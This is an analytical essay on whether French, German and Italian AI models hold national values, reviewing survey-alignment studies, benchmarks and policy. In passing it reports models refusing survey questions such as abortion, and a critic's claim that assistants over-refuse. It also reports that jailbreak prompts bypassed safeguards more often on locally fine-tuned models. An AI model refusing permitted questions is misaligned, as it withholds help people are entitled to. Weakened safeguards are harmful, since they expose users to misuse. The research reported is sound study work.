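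A national commitment would have to be about the reasons behind the laws, such as the neutrality of the French state or the German refusal to use people as means. These reasons change less often than statutes. But they are also open to dispute within each country, as the narrow French vote shows, so a developer who chose them would be taking a side.

The objection is weakest when there is no law to report. Suppose a newly independent island is drafting its first laws and asks a model whether to allow assisted suicide for healthy adults, let teachers wear headscarves and include a question about race in the census. The model can describe what other countries do, but to make a recommendation it has to give some reasons more weight than others. A model with French commitments would recommend against all three. One with German commitments would lean toward allowing the first two, with safeguards,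 and would give the same advice when asked in French.

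## Do models built at home answer more like people at home?

Most tests of existing models are easier than advising a new island state. Researchers give survey questions to models from several countries and check whether each model's answers are closest to those of people in the country where it was built. A model with French commitments should pass this test, but a model without them could pass too. So far, a model's country of origin seems to make little difference to its answers, but there is little evidence on European models, and much of it concerns one company, Mistral.

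### Measuring a home advantage

Suppose a French model has an alignment score of 0.71 with French people, and an American model has a score of 0.60 with them. This looks like a home advantage until we learn that the French model scores 0.70 with everyone else and the American one 0.58. The French model is closer to people everywhere, perhaps because it gives moderate answers, and its lead is slightly smaller in France than abroad. A home advantage is therefore a difference between two leads:

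home advantage = (home model's score − foreign model's score, with people at home) − (home model's score − foreign model's score, with people elsewhere)

In this invented example, the difference is 0.11 − 0.12, or −0.01. Measuring it requires models from at least two countries and survey answers from at least two populations, and few studies have both.

### Chinese and American models

In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave ten Chinese and ten American models two questionnaires. One has 36 statements about moral concerns such as loyalty, equality and purity. The other has 19 questions from the World Values Survey about whether acts such as divorce or euthanasia can be justified. A total of 2,808 Chinese and 2,357 American participants had answered these 19 questions. The researchers gave each model every item 20 times, in English and in Chinese,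 and averaged the answers.

They then compared each model's pattern of priorities with each person's. They rescaled every set of ratings to an average of zero, so that a habit of choosing high numbers would not affect the comparison. Then they calculated the cosine similarity between each model's ratings and each person's, which is 1 if the two patterns match perfectly and around 0 if they are unrelated.

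All the models, including the Chinese ones, answered both questionnaires more like Americans than like Chinese people. On the World Values Survey questions, the models' similarity to Chinese participants was 0.30 lower than their similarity to American ones. The gap was about 0.285 for the Chinese models and 0.315 for the American ones, a home advantage of only 0.03. Haslett and colleagues found no home advantage on the moral questionnaire.

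The moral questionnaire may be a poor test because it hardly distinguishes Chinese from American participants. The average Chinese ratings were slightly closer to individual Americans' ratings than to individual Chinese participants' ratings. The World Values Survey questions do distinguish the two groups, but five models refused to answer some of them, such as the one on abortion, and were left out of the main comparison.

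Haslett and colleagues also compared origin with two simpler ways of changing a model's answers. On the World Values Survey questions, asking in the participants' language raised similarity by 0.042, and telling the model that it had their nationality raised it by 0.038. Coming from their country raised it by 0.008. Stating the nationality in a single line of instruction thus had almost five times the effect of building the model in that country, but most of the gap remained.

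*An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* provides less direct evidence for the same conclusion. The researchers told five American and five Chinese models to answer a 24-question survey by the psychologist Geert Hofstede as an average person from each of 20 countries. Both groups of models portrayed Americans more accurately than they portrayed Chinese people, and the Chinese models portrayed Americans more accurately than the American models did.

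This study covers Germany and France, but not Italy. It rates accuracy with a ratio:

ratio = country's distance from the world average ÷ models' distance from the country's real scores

The United States scores 1.99, Germany 1.13, France 0.96 and China 0.87. A model that gave the world average for every country would score 1 for each. By this measure, the models captured only a little of what distinguishes Germans from the rest of the world, and nothing of what distinguishes the French. But role play tests a model's knowledge of a country, so the study cannot show whether a model's ordinary answers favour its makers' values.

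There is some contrary evidence. Haslett and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Liu and colleagues in which two American models expressed individualist values and two Chinese models expressed collectivist ones, but the study's only human participants were 30 Chinese students. The sharp differences that Buyl and colleagues found over Hong Kong politicians are harder to dismiss, but models that disagree about the Chinese state may still give much the same answers about divorce.

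### Mistral's models and the European Social Survey

In August 2026, Wightman and colleagues published the largest comparison between a European company's models and European people. They used interviews conducted in 2023 and 2024 in 29 European countries and Israel, including 1,771 people in France, 2,420 in Germany and 2,865 in Italy. The first column of figures gives each model's alignment score with all participants, on all the questions it answered. The second shows how much its average score varied between countries, as a standard deviation, using only the questions that every model answered.

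| Model | Overall score | Variation between countries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.746 | 0.021 |
| Mistral Large | 0.717 | 0.017 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.705 | 0.032 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.695 | 0.026 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.634 | 0.023 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0.632 | 0.023 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5, high reasoning | 0.614 | 0.030 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5, medium reasoning | 0.610 | 0.030 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.609 | 0.025 |
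| GPT-5.5 | 0.607 | 0.025 |

Mistral's models are at both ends of the table, and the 0.107 gap between their highest and lowest scores is more than three quarters of the 0.139 gap across all models. Mistral Medium scores almost the same as OpenAI's models, while Wightman and colleagues describe Mistral Large as an outlier in its answers. We would expect Mistral's models to resemble one another if the company had given them a French outlook.

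The overall scores are too unstable to support a ranking of the companies. When the researchers resampled each model's repeated answers, the plausible range for DeepSeek V4 ran from 0.594 to 0.650. They conclude that a model's specific score means little, but that the differences between groups of people are stable.

Average scores across all ten models were highest for people in Sweden and lowest for people in Bulgaria, with a gap of 0.09. Scores were generally high for Scandinavian and central European countries and low for some Balkan and Baltic countries. The results for France, Germany and Italy appear only in charts. In one that adjusts for differences in population make-up, Italy seems to rank below Germany.

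Wightman and colleagues did not calculate a home advantage for Mistral in France. They report that the pattern of high-scoring and low-scoring groups was similar across models, so a small French advantage is possible but a large one is unlikely. Their code and the survey data are public, so anyone could apply the formula above to Mistral's three entries.

The second column gives another reason for doubt. A model with strongly French views should be clearly closer to some countries than to others, but Mistral Large's scores varied less between countries than any other model's. This is probably because it often chose the middle of the scale, which is about equally far from every country's answers. Mistral Medium's scores varied more, but no more than Claude Opus 4.6's.

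The researchers asked all their questions in English, which may have hidden a French tendency. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) reports that the language of a prompt can significantly steer models toward a country's opinions, and in Bladon and Bent's experiment a Mistral model favoured France only when they prompted it in French. However, Amayuelas and colleagues found that the effects of language varied by topic, so prompting in French would not reliably make the answers more French. A tendency that disappears in English would also not be a commitment, though it might be all that matters to a French school, where pupils write in French.

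Mistral has since released Large 4, so even this recent study describes models that are no longer the company's best.

### Education, income and religion

Wightman and colleagues also tested whether a person's country predicts their closeness to a model better than their personal characteristics do. For most models, country alone explained between 15% and 22% of the variation in closeness between individuals. The lowest figure was 7.3%, for Mistral Large, and the highest was 27.8%, for Claude Opus 4.6. Fifteen personal characteristics together, including age, education, income, occupation and religion, explained about as much as country did, or less. Country and personal characteristics combined explained between 27.8% and 42.8%, depending on the model.

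Education and wealth seem to explain little of the difference in scores between countries, such as Sweden and Bulgaria. The researchers gave more weight to people who were unusual for their country, until every country had roughly the same mix of characteristics. The differences between countries hardly shrank. For GPT-5.5, for example, the standard deviation fell only from 0.0249 to 0.0241.

Within countries, the models' answers were closest to those of people with more education, higher incomes and office jobs. The most financially comfortable people scored 0.039 higher on similarity to the models than the least comfortable. Muslims scored 0.051 lower than Protestants, the largest gap for any personal characteristic, and Catholics also scored lower than Protestants. More religious people generally had lower scores. Wightman and colleagues think the questions on homosexuality and equality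 between men and women may account for much of this, because most models either refuse to answer them or support equal rights.

These percentages describe how far people are from a model, and two people can be equally far from it while disagreeing completely with each other. They also cover 30 countries, from Iceland to Ukraine, and nationality would probably explain less among only the French, Germans and Italians.

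For the OpenAI, DeepSeek and Mistral Medium models, country explained much less of the variation on the 21 questions about Schwartz's basic values than on a longer list that also included opinions on European unification, climate change and income inequality. A developer who wanted a noticeably national model would therefore do better to start with practical disputes than with abstract values.

### German constitutional values

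The strongest claim that European models hold European values comes from the Bundesdruckerei, the German state's printing and security company. In *MÖVE*, Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) tested 39 models for use in German public administration. The models had to summarise documents, answer questions and write about eight values from the German constitution: human dignity, freedom, equality, democracy, the rule of law, social justice, peace and environmental protection.

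The prompts, all in German, set up a political talk show and presented each value in five ways, from positive to critical. With ten repetitions, every model wrote 400 texts. The researchers labelled each text as for the value, neutral or against it, and calculated a score for each set of ten:

score = (2 × number for + number neutral) ÷ 20

Six texts in favour, three neutral and one against would give 15 ÷ 20, or 0.75. The researchers labelled the texts in two ways, using either a large language model or GottBERT, a smaller German model that they had trained on the reasons political parties gave for their positions in the Wahl-O-Mat, a popular online guide for voters.

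With GottBERT, European models had the highest median score on most of the eight values, followed by American and then Chinese ones. With the language model as judge, nearly all the scores were high and the regions were hard to tell apart. The clearest difference was on freedom, where the median was 0.83 for European models and 0.67 for Chinese ones. For some individual models, the two methods gave very different results:

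| Model | Developer's region | Language model as judge | GottBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | United States | 0.986 | 0.871 |
| Qwen3 30B | China | 0.978 | 0.606 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | United States | 0.976 | 0.621 |
| SauerkrautLM Mixtral | Europe | 0.969 | 0.896 |
| DeepSeek R1 | China | 0.964 | 0.588 |
| Apertus 8B | Europe | 0.960 | 0.904 |

The judge's scores put all six models in the top ten, but GottBERT's put three of them in the bottom ten. Both methods labelled the same kind of texts, so at least one must have been measuring something other than support for the constitution. Small models scored lowest under the judge but highest on most values under GottBERT.

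Dalerci and colleagues explain that a score mostly reflects how one-sided a text is. A text that defends freedom and then discusses its proper limits may count as neutral, while one that only praises freedom counts as in favour. Mistral Large 3 had the lowest GottBERT score, 0.536. It is more likely that the model wrote the most balanced texts than that Europe's best-known developer built the model least attached to the German constitution. German judges also weigh freedom against other values, so a high score is not obviously more German.

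Another weakness of the regional averages is that Dalerci and colleagues sorted models by the location of the last organisation to work on them. Nous Hermes 2 Mixtral therefore counts as American, although Mistral made its base model, and SauerkrautLM Phi-3 counts as European, although Microsoft made its base model. The researchers say their results support the idea that European models absorb European values, but that the idea needs further proof.

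Even a perfect version of this test could not identify a German model, because an American or an Italian would also defend dignity, freedom and democracy. It would be better to ask whether to shoot down the hijacked airliner, since a model might praise human dignity in all of its texts and still recommend shooting the plane down.

American models seem to differ from German opinion on at least one scale, so a German model may have something to correct. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) compares the advice of Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini with World Values Survey results on a scale from collectivist to individualist. The advice was more individualist than German opinion by 0.68 points, not far below the gap of 0.82 for India, but less individualist than Japanese opinion by 0.43. Whether Teuken or Soofi S would come any closer to German opinion is an open question.

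### National models built on foreign ones

A home advantage would be easier to detect in India than in Europe, because Indian and American opinions differ so much. *Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2026) compared six models trained or adapted for India with six global ones, including GPT-4o and a Mistral model.

They first placed all the models on the Inglehart–Welzel map by asking each one the map's ten questions 100 times. With ordinary English prompts, the United States was closer to India on the map than any of the Indian models were.

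They then took 94 questions from Pew's global surveys on which Indians and Americans disagree, and measured which country's answers a model's answers resembled more:

tilt = (similarity to India − similarity to the US) ÷ (1 − similarity between India and the US)

The tilt would be +1 for a model that reproduced the Indian answers exactly and −1 for one that reproduced the American answers. No model, Indian or global, had a statistically significant tilt toward India. Sarvam-M, the Indian model that came closest to India on the map, had a tilt of −0.22. Prompting in Hindi gave two models a small tilt toward India, at most 0.07.

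One question asked whether military rule would be a good way to govern the country. Only 17% of Indians answered "very bad", compared with 63% of Americans. Sarvam-M gave that answer a probability of 98%, which is closer to the American share but still far above it, so "American" describes its stance only roughly. A developer might also hesitate to correct this difference, since a model that matched Indian opinion more closely would have to rate military rule more favorably.

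Sarvam-M is a further trained version of a French model from Mistral. On the map, the Mistral model was closer to India than Sarvam-M was, and it also leaned less toward the United States on the Pew questions. Adaptation did not reliably add knowledge either. Accuracy on questions about Indian customs fell from 81% for the Mistral model to 79% for Sarvam-M, and from 57% for a Llama model to 45% for Gajendra, an Indian model based on it.

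Agarwal and colleagues also had 115 Indians write short texts on topics such as a favourite festival or food. Some wrote unaided, while others received suggestions from GPT-4o or Sarvam-M. Suggestions from both models introduced Western or exoticised descriptions into the texts.

The researchers blame a shortage of text rooted in Indian life, above all in pretraining. That shortage is much less severe for French, German or Italian. The Indian models were also small, at most 24 billion parameters, and several were adapted from foreign models. The results are therefore a strong warning for a European team that plans to adapt Llama or Qwen, but a weaker one for a team like Soofi's, which trained its own weights.

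#### Knowledge of the home country

*Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared ten models, including Mistral's largest at the time, across six languages. Despite its title, the paper mostly tested national knowledge. The French questions came from naturalisation exams and online quizzes, and GPT-4o answered 98.1% of them correctly, against 95.2% for Mistral. Those percentages fit a test of 105 questions, in which case the difference would be three questions. GPT-4o also beat the Korean and Thai models in their own languages. Alibaba's Qwen was the exception, scoring 85.3% on the Chinese questions against GPT-4o's 81.7%.

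Native speakers also rated longer answers from 1 to 5 for how well they fitted local norms. In French, GPT-4o received 4.9 and Mistral 4.8. With only 15 raters for all six languages, this difference is too small to show that either model fits French norms better.

More worryingly, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards worked about two to three times as often on two versions of Llama 3 adapted by Thai and Swedish developers as on the original. Further training for local use can evidently weaken values a model already has, including ones the local developers presumably wanted to keep.

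*MÖVE* also tested whether the models could identify the positions of 64 German parties on election issues. DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o Mini tied for first at 67.1% accuracy, and the best European model, Mistral Small 3.1, reached 64.5%. France and Germany don't seem to need home-built models for this kind of knowledge.

### The missing Italian evidence

There appears to be no published comparison of Minerva or Velvet with Italian public opinion. The closest substitute is *Challenging the Abilities of Large Language Models in Italian* (2025), which includes a task that asks models to rewrite sentences in gender-neutral language. Minerva mostly kept the masculine forms, as many Italians would, since the masculine is traditional for mixed groups. Limited ability explains this better than a traditional view of grammar does, because the task asked for a neutral version and smaller models generally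 struggled with it. Another task invited models to complete sentences with harmful stereotypes, and all of them avoided doing so.

The lack of a test is unfortunate because Minerva did not start from a foreign model, so its pretrained version might show whether a large share of Italian text is enough to make a model answer more like Italians. The finished version's results would be harder to interpret. *Language, Language Models, and What We're Talking About* (2026), which attacks the idea of "Italian models", points out that Minerva's post-training data mixed native Italian with translated and machine-written examples.

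### Two arguments about Mistral's assistant

In early 2025 the philosopher Sami Biasoni, who teaches at the French business school ESSEC, complained that Le Chat, Mistral's assistant, was not French enough. His essay, published in English by Worldcrunch, reports a test of Le Chat for what he calls wokeism, with six questions under five headings. Le Chat agreed that there is systemic oppression in France, citing police identity checks. It said that sharing pronouns before meetings could be respectful, but advised against making people do it. It also suggested keeping the statues of sexist men and adding an explanatory plaque.

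Biasoni found Le Chat more sensible than its competitors, most of which, he writes, would let a person die rather than utter a racist insult. But he thought its idea of systemic oppression was "very Anglo-Saxon" and contrary to majority opinion, since a 2021 poll by the French institute IFOP found that fewer than 20% of the French accepted the theory of systemic racism. If he is right, Le Chat gives France economic sovereignty but repeats an American idea that most French people reject.

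Six questions can't establish this. Biasoni reports one answer to each, and a different wording might have produced another. Le Chat otherwise explained the complexity of each issue without taking a side, so he told it to answer sincerely in no more than five lines. That instruction helped to create the stances he criticises. All six questions test for the same fault, so a model with conservative views on taxes or policing could have failed just as easily. The poll was about racism, while Le Chat's answer on oppression also covered violence against gay and transgender people. The essay also prints no answers from American models, so it can't show whether Le Chat is any less French than they are.

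His best evidence is a pair of questions about whether society should accept antifascist and far-right movements. Le Chat described antifascist movements as possibly "a necessary response" and far-right movements as possibly an attack on democratic values. This resembles the tests in which researchers swap the two sides of a question. But the two movements differ in more than their politics, and the answers to a single pair of questions could easily differ by chance.

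DataEthics.eu's *Are you all for European Values, Chose a European AI Service* concludes the opposite, that European models reflect European values such as privacy, equality and welfare. It asked six models, including Mistral, Apertus, Claude and Qwen, which values American, Chinese and European models reflect, and they gave generally similar descriptions of the three regions. That is evidence that the models were trained on much the same commentary about themselves. If their values really differed by region, one would expect Qwen and Mistral to disagree on questions that aren't about the models themselves.

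### Why might origin matter so little?

The simplest explanation is that developers everywhere train on much the same text. If so, models should differ more when their pretraining text does, and the difference should be visible before post-training. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* found some support for this, since models portrayed a country more accurately when more web content existed in its language. But that correlation depends heavily on the United States, which is far ahead of every other country on both measures.

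Chinese models are evidence against this explanation. *Do Chinese models speak Chinese languages?* (Wang, Jo and Mimno, 2026) compared six Chinese and four Western models on 21 languages and varieties. The Chinese models were better at Mandarin, probably because their developers had trained them on more of it. Yet the Chinese models that Haslett and colleagues tested were hardly any closer to Chinese people's values. Training on more text in a language may improve a model's command of it without much changing the values in its answers.

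Competition could also make models alike. Wang and colleagues found that, in languages other than Mandarin, the two groups had almost the same strengths and weaknesses, with a correlation of 0.93. The Chinese models handled French and German well but sometimes could not identify Kazakh or Uyghur, which minorities in China speak. The researchers suspect that developers everywhere aim for the same international benchmarks and share training resources. If such pressures also shape values, finished models should be more alike than their pretrained versions, and models trained on example answers written by another company's models should end up closest to that company's models. Murthy and colleagues' finding that differences narrowed during post-training fits this, but Qwen's move toward China in Bladon and Bent's experiment does not.

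Another possibility is that hardly any developers have tried to build a model with national values. If so, national differences should appear only on subjects where a developer has a reason to create them. This explanation fits the Chinese evidence best. Chinese regulators care a great deal about how a model describes Hong Kong activists and much less about whether it calls divorce justifiable, and Chinese models differ from American ones mainly in how they describe the activists. It would also explain Mistral's results, since Mistral's customers rarely ask for French ethics. If the explanation is right, a French team that trained a model on French answers about secularism would get a model that gives French answers on secularism and otherwise answers much like other models.

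The pattern within countries suggests that models everywhere may lean toward the views of people who are educated, well off and not very religious. If so, French and American models should both be closer to French graduates than to French people who left school early, and changing where a model is built would not change that gap. Wightman and colleagues' results are consistent with this, but they average over all the companies and do not show whether the gap comes from the people who wrote the training text, the raters or the developers' own choices.

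Finally, the tests may be too crude to detect a home advantage. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) gave twenty models everyday dilemmas based on the two axes of the Inglehart–Welzel map. Changing the role, topic, language or other settings could move a model's score by more than 20% of the scale, but the models stayed in much the same order. Researchers can therefore rank models by how secular they are with some confidence, but they can't say that a model is exactly as secular as France. Didenko and colleagues also cite a study in which models' questionnaire answers had almost no correlation (0.04) with the values in their free text. If the tests are at fault, a home advantage should emerge when researchers use the home language, longer answers and the questions on which countries differ most. For China and the United States, the questions were sensitive enough to show a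 large gap between the two peoples, but the home advantage was still only a tenth of that gap. Tests of French, German and Italian models would have to detect a much smaller effect.

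## Would shared Western values make the differences small in practice?

A home advantage that takes a very sensitive test to detect might also be too small to matter to users. France, Germany, Italy and the United States all have free elections, fair trials and freedom of religion, and few people in these countries want a model that rejects these principles. Most requests to a model concern everyday tasks such as homework, recipes and spreadsheets. Developers in Paris, Munich and California train on much the same web pages with much the same methods, so their models should turn out alike even where their countries differ. Companies also want to sell to everybody, so they have a reason to avoid giving offence. On this view, a French model would answer almost every request as an American one does, and a government that paid for it would get a model with only slightly different values.

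Writers tend to make only part of this argument. MacAndrew (2026), in *AI may sound human...but whose values does it reflect?*, suggests that models' Western outlook "may feel relatively natural" in Canada or the United States, because Canadian political culture overlaps with the liberal democratic norms of Western Europe. The American investor Tunguz writes that "a computer program has no politics." He thinks a model's worldview doesn't matter for everyday uses such as writing code or sorting images, but does matter for marketing and customer support, which have to match the values of the people they address.

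Mensch told The New York Times that French and American values differ in subtle but important ways. One could accept that these differences are subtle and still doubt that they are important. He was also comparing France only with the United States, which leaves open whether a French model would differ noticeably from a German or Italian one.

### Agreement on principles

There is good evidence that Western countries have similar values when compared with the rest of the world. "Which Humans?", by the psychologist Mohammad Atari and colleagues at Harvard, compared ChatGPT's answers to the World Values Survey with those of 94,278 people from 65 nations. When the researchers treated ChatGPT as another country, it grouped with the Western democracies. According to MacAndrew, its answers were closest to those of Germany, Britain, Australia and New Zealand. The researchers got much the same result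 with newer models and with questions in Spanish.

So an American company's model may already be fairly close to German opinion, perhaps closer than to American opinion, since the United States is not among the four nearest countries. But a map that also includes Egypt and Japan makes any two Western countries look close. Germans and Italians can be close on such a map and still disagree sharply about whether employers should prefer nationals. The gap in individualism between German opinion and the advice of three American assistants suggests that a model can also be close to German opinion overall but far from it on one subject.

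The American philosopher Michael Walzer explained how people can agree on principles and still disagree about what to do. In *Thick and Thin* (1994), he recalls watching television footage of a 1989 march in Prague where people carried signs with words such as "Truth" and "Justice". He understood at once that they wanted an end to official lies and arbitrary arrests, and he could have marched with them. But he thought that when the same people designed a health service or a school system, they would draw on their own history and might not choose what an American would.

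Walzer calls the morality he shared with the marchers "thin" and the fuller morality a community works out over generations "thick". He thinks people learn a thick morality at home and discover the thin one when they meet strangers and find that their moralities overlap, rather than starting with thin principles and adding local detail later. If he is right, two countries' agreement on thin principles is little evidence of how much they will agree on the rest.

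French and German law both protect religious freedom and state neutrality, but when a teacher wears a headscarf, French law puts neutrality first and German law usually puts her freedom first. Both countries accept both principles, but they rank them differently and disagree about what neutrality requires. This also helps explain why so many models could praise dignity and freedom in the German test of constitutional values, since a model can praise a principle without ranking it against others.

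Walzer's distinction weakens the claim that shared principles lead to shared answers, but it does not show that the answers often differ. How often they differ depends on what people ask.

### What people ask

The largest study of use is OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025). It used a language model to sort one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations, dated May 2024 to June 2025, into 24 categories. By the end of that period, users were asking for practical guidance in 29% of messages, information in 24% and help with writing in 24%. About two thirds of the writing requests were to change text the user had supplied, for example by editing or translating it. Over the whole period, computer programming made up 4.2% of messages, and relationships and personal reflection 1.9%.

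None of the 24 categories covers politics, religion or morals. A question about abortion might count as health advice or a request for information, and help with an essay on secularism might count as tutoring, which made up 10.2% of messages. The study supports the claim that most requests are practical, but it gives no figure for those that touch on disputed values. It also leaves out users who say they are under 18, which excludes most of the school pupils whose questions would matter to an education ministry.

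*Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025), a study by Anthropic, seems at first to point the other way. The researchers collected 700,000 conversations with Claude from one week in February 2025 and kept the 44% in which Claude's answers relied on significant interpretation rather than mainly on facts. They then had Claude models list the values that appeared to influence each answer. The models identified at least one value in 98.6% of these conversations.

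France and the United States would not argue over most of these values. The most common were helpfulness (in 23.4% of the conversations), professionalism (22.9%), transparency (17.4%), clarity (16.6%) and thoroughness (14.3%). Huang and colleagues counted 3,307 different values, but three quarters of them each made up less than 0.04% of the total. Countries could easily differ on some of the rare ones, such as respect for one's parents and national security.

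Claude also rarely resisted its users' values. It did so in 5.4% of the conversations in the sample, and supported them, strongly or mildly, in about 43%. Strong resistance occurred in 3.0% of conversations, mostly in response to requests for harmful or explicit material, which a French model would presumably refuse too. When Claude was supportive and the user had expressed a value, Claude often expressed the same one. French people bring French assumptions to their questions, so some of what a national model is supposed to provide may come from its users.

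But counting conflicts misses cases in which a user has no firm view and adopts the model's. Someone who asks whether to move her elderly father into a care home may not notice that the answer puts her own career first. She would then have no reason to object, and a researcher who looked only for disagreement would miss the influence too. Claude also produced the study's labels, and it may have been inclined to see its own answers as helpful.

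### How many answers would differ?

Neither company counted the requests that models with different national values would answer differently. A rough estimate is still possible if we assume what share of requests touch disputed values and what share of those requests two national models would answer differently.

share of all answers that differ = share of requests on disputed values × share of those answered differently

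If 3% of requests involve disputed values and the models differ on a tenth of those requests, 0.3% of all answers differ. The table applies this and two other sets of assumptions to a service that receives 10 million requests a day. The first two columns of percentages are guesses.

| Assumptions | Requests on disputed values | Of these, answered differently | All answers that differ | Differing answers a day |
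|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1% | 3% | 0.03% | 3,000 |
| Middle | 3% | 10% | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| High | 10% | 20% | 2% | 200,000 |

The highest result is almost seventy times the lowest, so the estimate is mainly useful for showing what researchers would need to measure. They could take a random sample of real requests, have a French, a German and an American model answer each one, and ask readers from the three countries to mark the pairs of answers that recommend different things or disagree about which side has to justify itself.

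The right row also depends on which countries are compared. On Pew's moral questions, France and Germany are nearly identical and both are far from the United States, so a low figure might fit France and Germany, and a middle one might fit either country and the United States. On bringing up children, the French and Germans disagree a good deal, so the order could be reversed.

Even the middle estimate of 0.3% is small for an individual. In July 2025, 700 million people sent ChatGPT about 18 billion messages a week, or about 26 each, according to Chatterji and colleagues. At that rate, an average user would receive an answer that depended on the model's nationality about once every three months. ChatGPT's consumer users together sent about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, so 0.3% would be nearly eight million answers a day.

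#### Rare questions that matter

Measuring the differences as a percentage of requests gives a question about a recipe the same weight as a question about ending a pregnancy. A woman may ask about an abortion once in her life, and the answer could matter more to her than all the others she receives that year. The questions on which countries differ tend to be of this kind, because their histories and laws have most strongly shaped how they treat birth, death, religion and the upbringing of children.

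This is a good objection to treating 0.3% as negligible, but it supports a national model less than it may seem to. People with such questions often need information first, and a well-informed foreign model can supply it. They are more likely to ask a doctor, a friend or a priest as well. The model's values probably have the most influence on moderately important decisions that people seldom discuss with a professional, such as how strictly to discipline a teenager.

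#### Small tilts and many users

A slight lean could also matter because the same model repeats it to all its users. Teachers hold different opinions about religion in schools, so their influence on pupils partly cancels out. If all their pupils consult one model instead, its lean does not cancel out.

The middle estimate of 30,000 differing answers a day comes to about 11 million a year. If one in a hundred changed a reader's mind, which is another guess, and each reader was a different person, about 110,000 people a year would hold a different opinion because of where their model came from. That could decide a close referendum if all the changes concerned its subject, but they would be hard to notice if they were spread over hundreds of subjects, from pocket money to assisted dying.

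A French model would have the same cumulative effect on the French. Replacing an American lean with a domestic one changes the direction of the influence but not its strength. A country worried mainly about the concentration of influence would do better to make sure its citizens use several models.

### How alike are the models?

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known evidence that language models resemble one another. It tested more than 70 models and reported detailed results for 25. Each model answered 100 open-ended requests 50 times each. The requests, such as writing a motto for a social media page, were based on real conversations. The study measured how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 for identical.

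Different models' answers to the same request had an average similarity of between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair, while answers to unrelated requests scored only 0.1 to 0.2. Nationality seemed to make little difference, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.82 with one of Alibaba's Qwen models and 0.81 with OpenAI's GPT-4o. When asked to describe a phone case, DeepSeek and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". Individual models were also repetitive. In 79% of cases, a model's 50 answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8.

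Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that unrelated requests are a poor baseline, because any two answers to the same request share a topic, a format and many words. Among pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, 20% to 32% still scored above 0.8. The pairs in *Artificial Hivemind* passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the original effect survives. Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time, and 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river. But time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, and simple changes to the prompt made the answers more diverse. Neither team measured how similar people's answers would be to one another.

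Their criticism matters even more for values. A short essay for the French headscarf ban and one against it would both mention schools, pupils, religion and neutrality, so they could score as very similar while taking opposite sides. *Artificial Hivemind* was also mostly about other things, since 58% of the requests in the larger collection it drew from asked for creative writing. It is fair evidence that models have similar habits of style and invention, but weak evidence that they agree on moral questions.

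A test by The Economist bears more directly on values. According to Tunguz, the magazine gave 25 leading models the World Values Survey and placed them on the map of countries. Most were in the self-expression half, but surprisingly far apart. GPT-4o, from San Francisco, and DeepSeek R1, from Hangzhou, were almost in the same place. DeepSeek R1 and the same company's V4 Flash were at opposite ends of the axis from traditional to secular values, and Grok was alone on the traditional side.

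If these positions are reliable, shared data and methods make models only partly alike. Models still differ in their answers about values, but the differences don't follow national borders. Tunguz attributes the similarities to shared training data and similar raters, and the differences to post-training choices. If post-training can move one company's models from one end of an axis to the other, a French developer should be able to move its own model deliberately. However, some of the distances may come from the question format, since changing it can shift a model's answers by more than the typical difference between countries.

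Models may also stop sharing the same training data. Mistral trained its early models partly on large amounts of 19th-century French literature, according to DT Next. But the copyright on those books has expired, so an American company can use them too.

### Do buyers want models that offend nobody?

Companies that buy models apparently pay little attention to values. Tunguz writes that in their requests for bids, they compare price, speed, benchmark scores and how much text a model can handle at once, but never worldview. This is one investor's impression, but it fits Mistral's experience with business customers.

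Buyers' lack of interest does not make models inoffensive, and if American companies are trying to offend nobody, they have not succeeded with American conservatives. *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (2026), from the Taiwanese news outlet 商傳媒, summarises a Washington Post test of leading chatbots on about 29 sensitive issues. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave purely left-leaning arguments on almost every issue. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 gave left-leaning arguments 43% of the time and both sides 47% of the time, but never gave only right-leaning arguments.

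"Left" here has its American meaning. Universal public health insurance and strict gun control are left-wing causes in the United States, but the right broadly supports them in much of Europe. A model that seems biased to a Texan may therefore seem unremarkable to someone in Lyon or Bologna. This fits the finding that ChatGPT's survey answers were closer to Germany's than to America's. It also gives Europeans a reason to think they could safely keep using American models, as long as those models don't change.

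### The American order on "woke AI"

The United States government does consider worldview when it buys AI models. On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed the order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first is truth-seeking, meaning that a model gives accurate answers and admits uncertainty. The second is ideological neutrality, meaning that a model does not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (quoted in Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). DEI, or diversity, equity and inclusion, refers to a range of programmes meant to help disadvantaged groups. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

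Trump's adviser David Sacks said the order was aimed mainly at DEI, according to Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025). So the order requires neutrality and uses one side's programmes as the example of what isn't neutral. Many Europeans would regard some of those programmes as a matter of basic fairness.

#### From the order to the contracts

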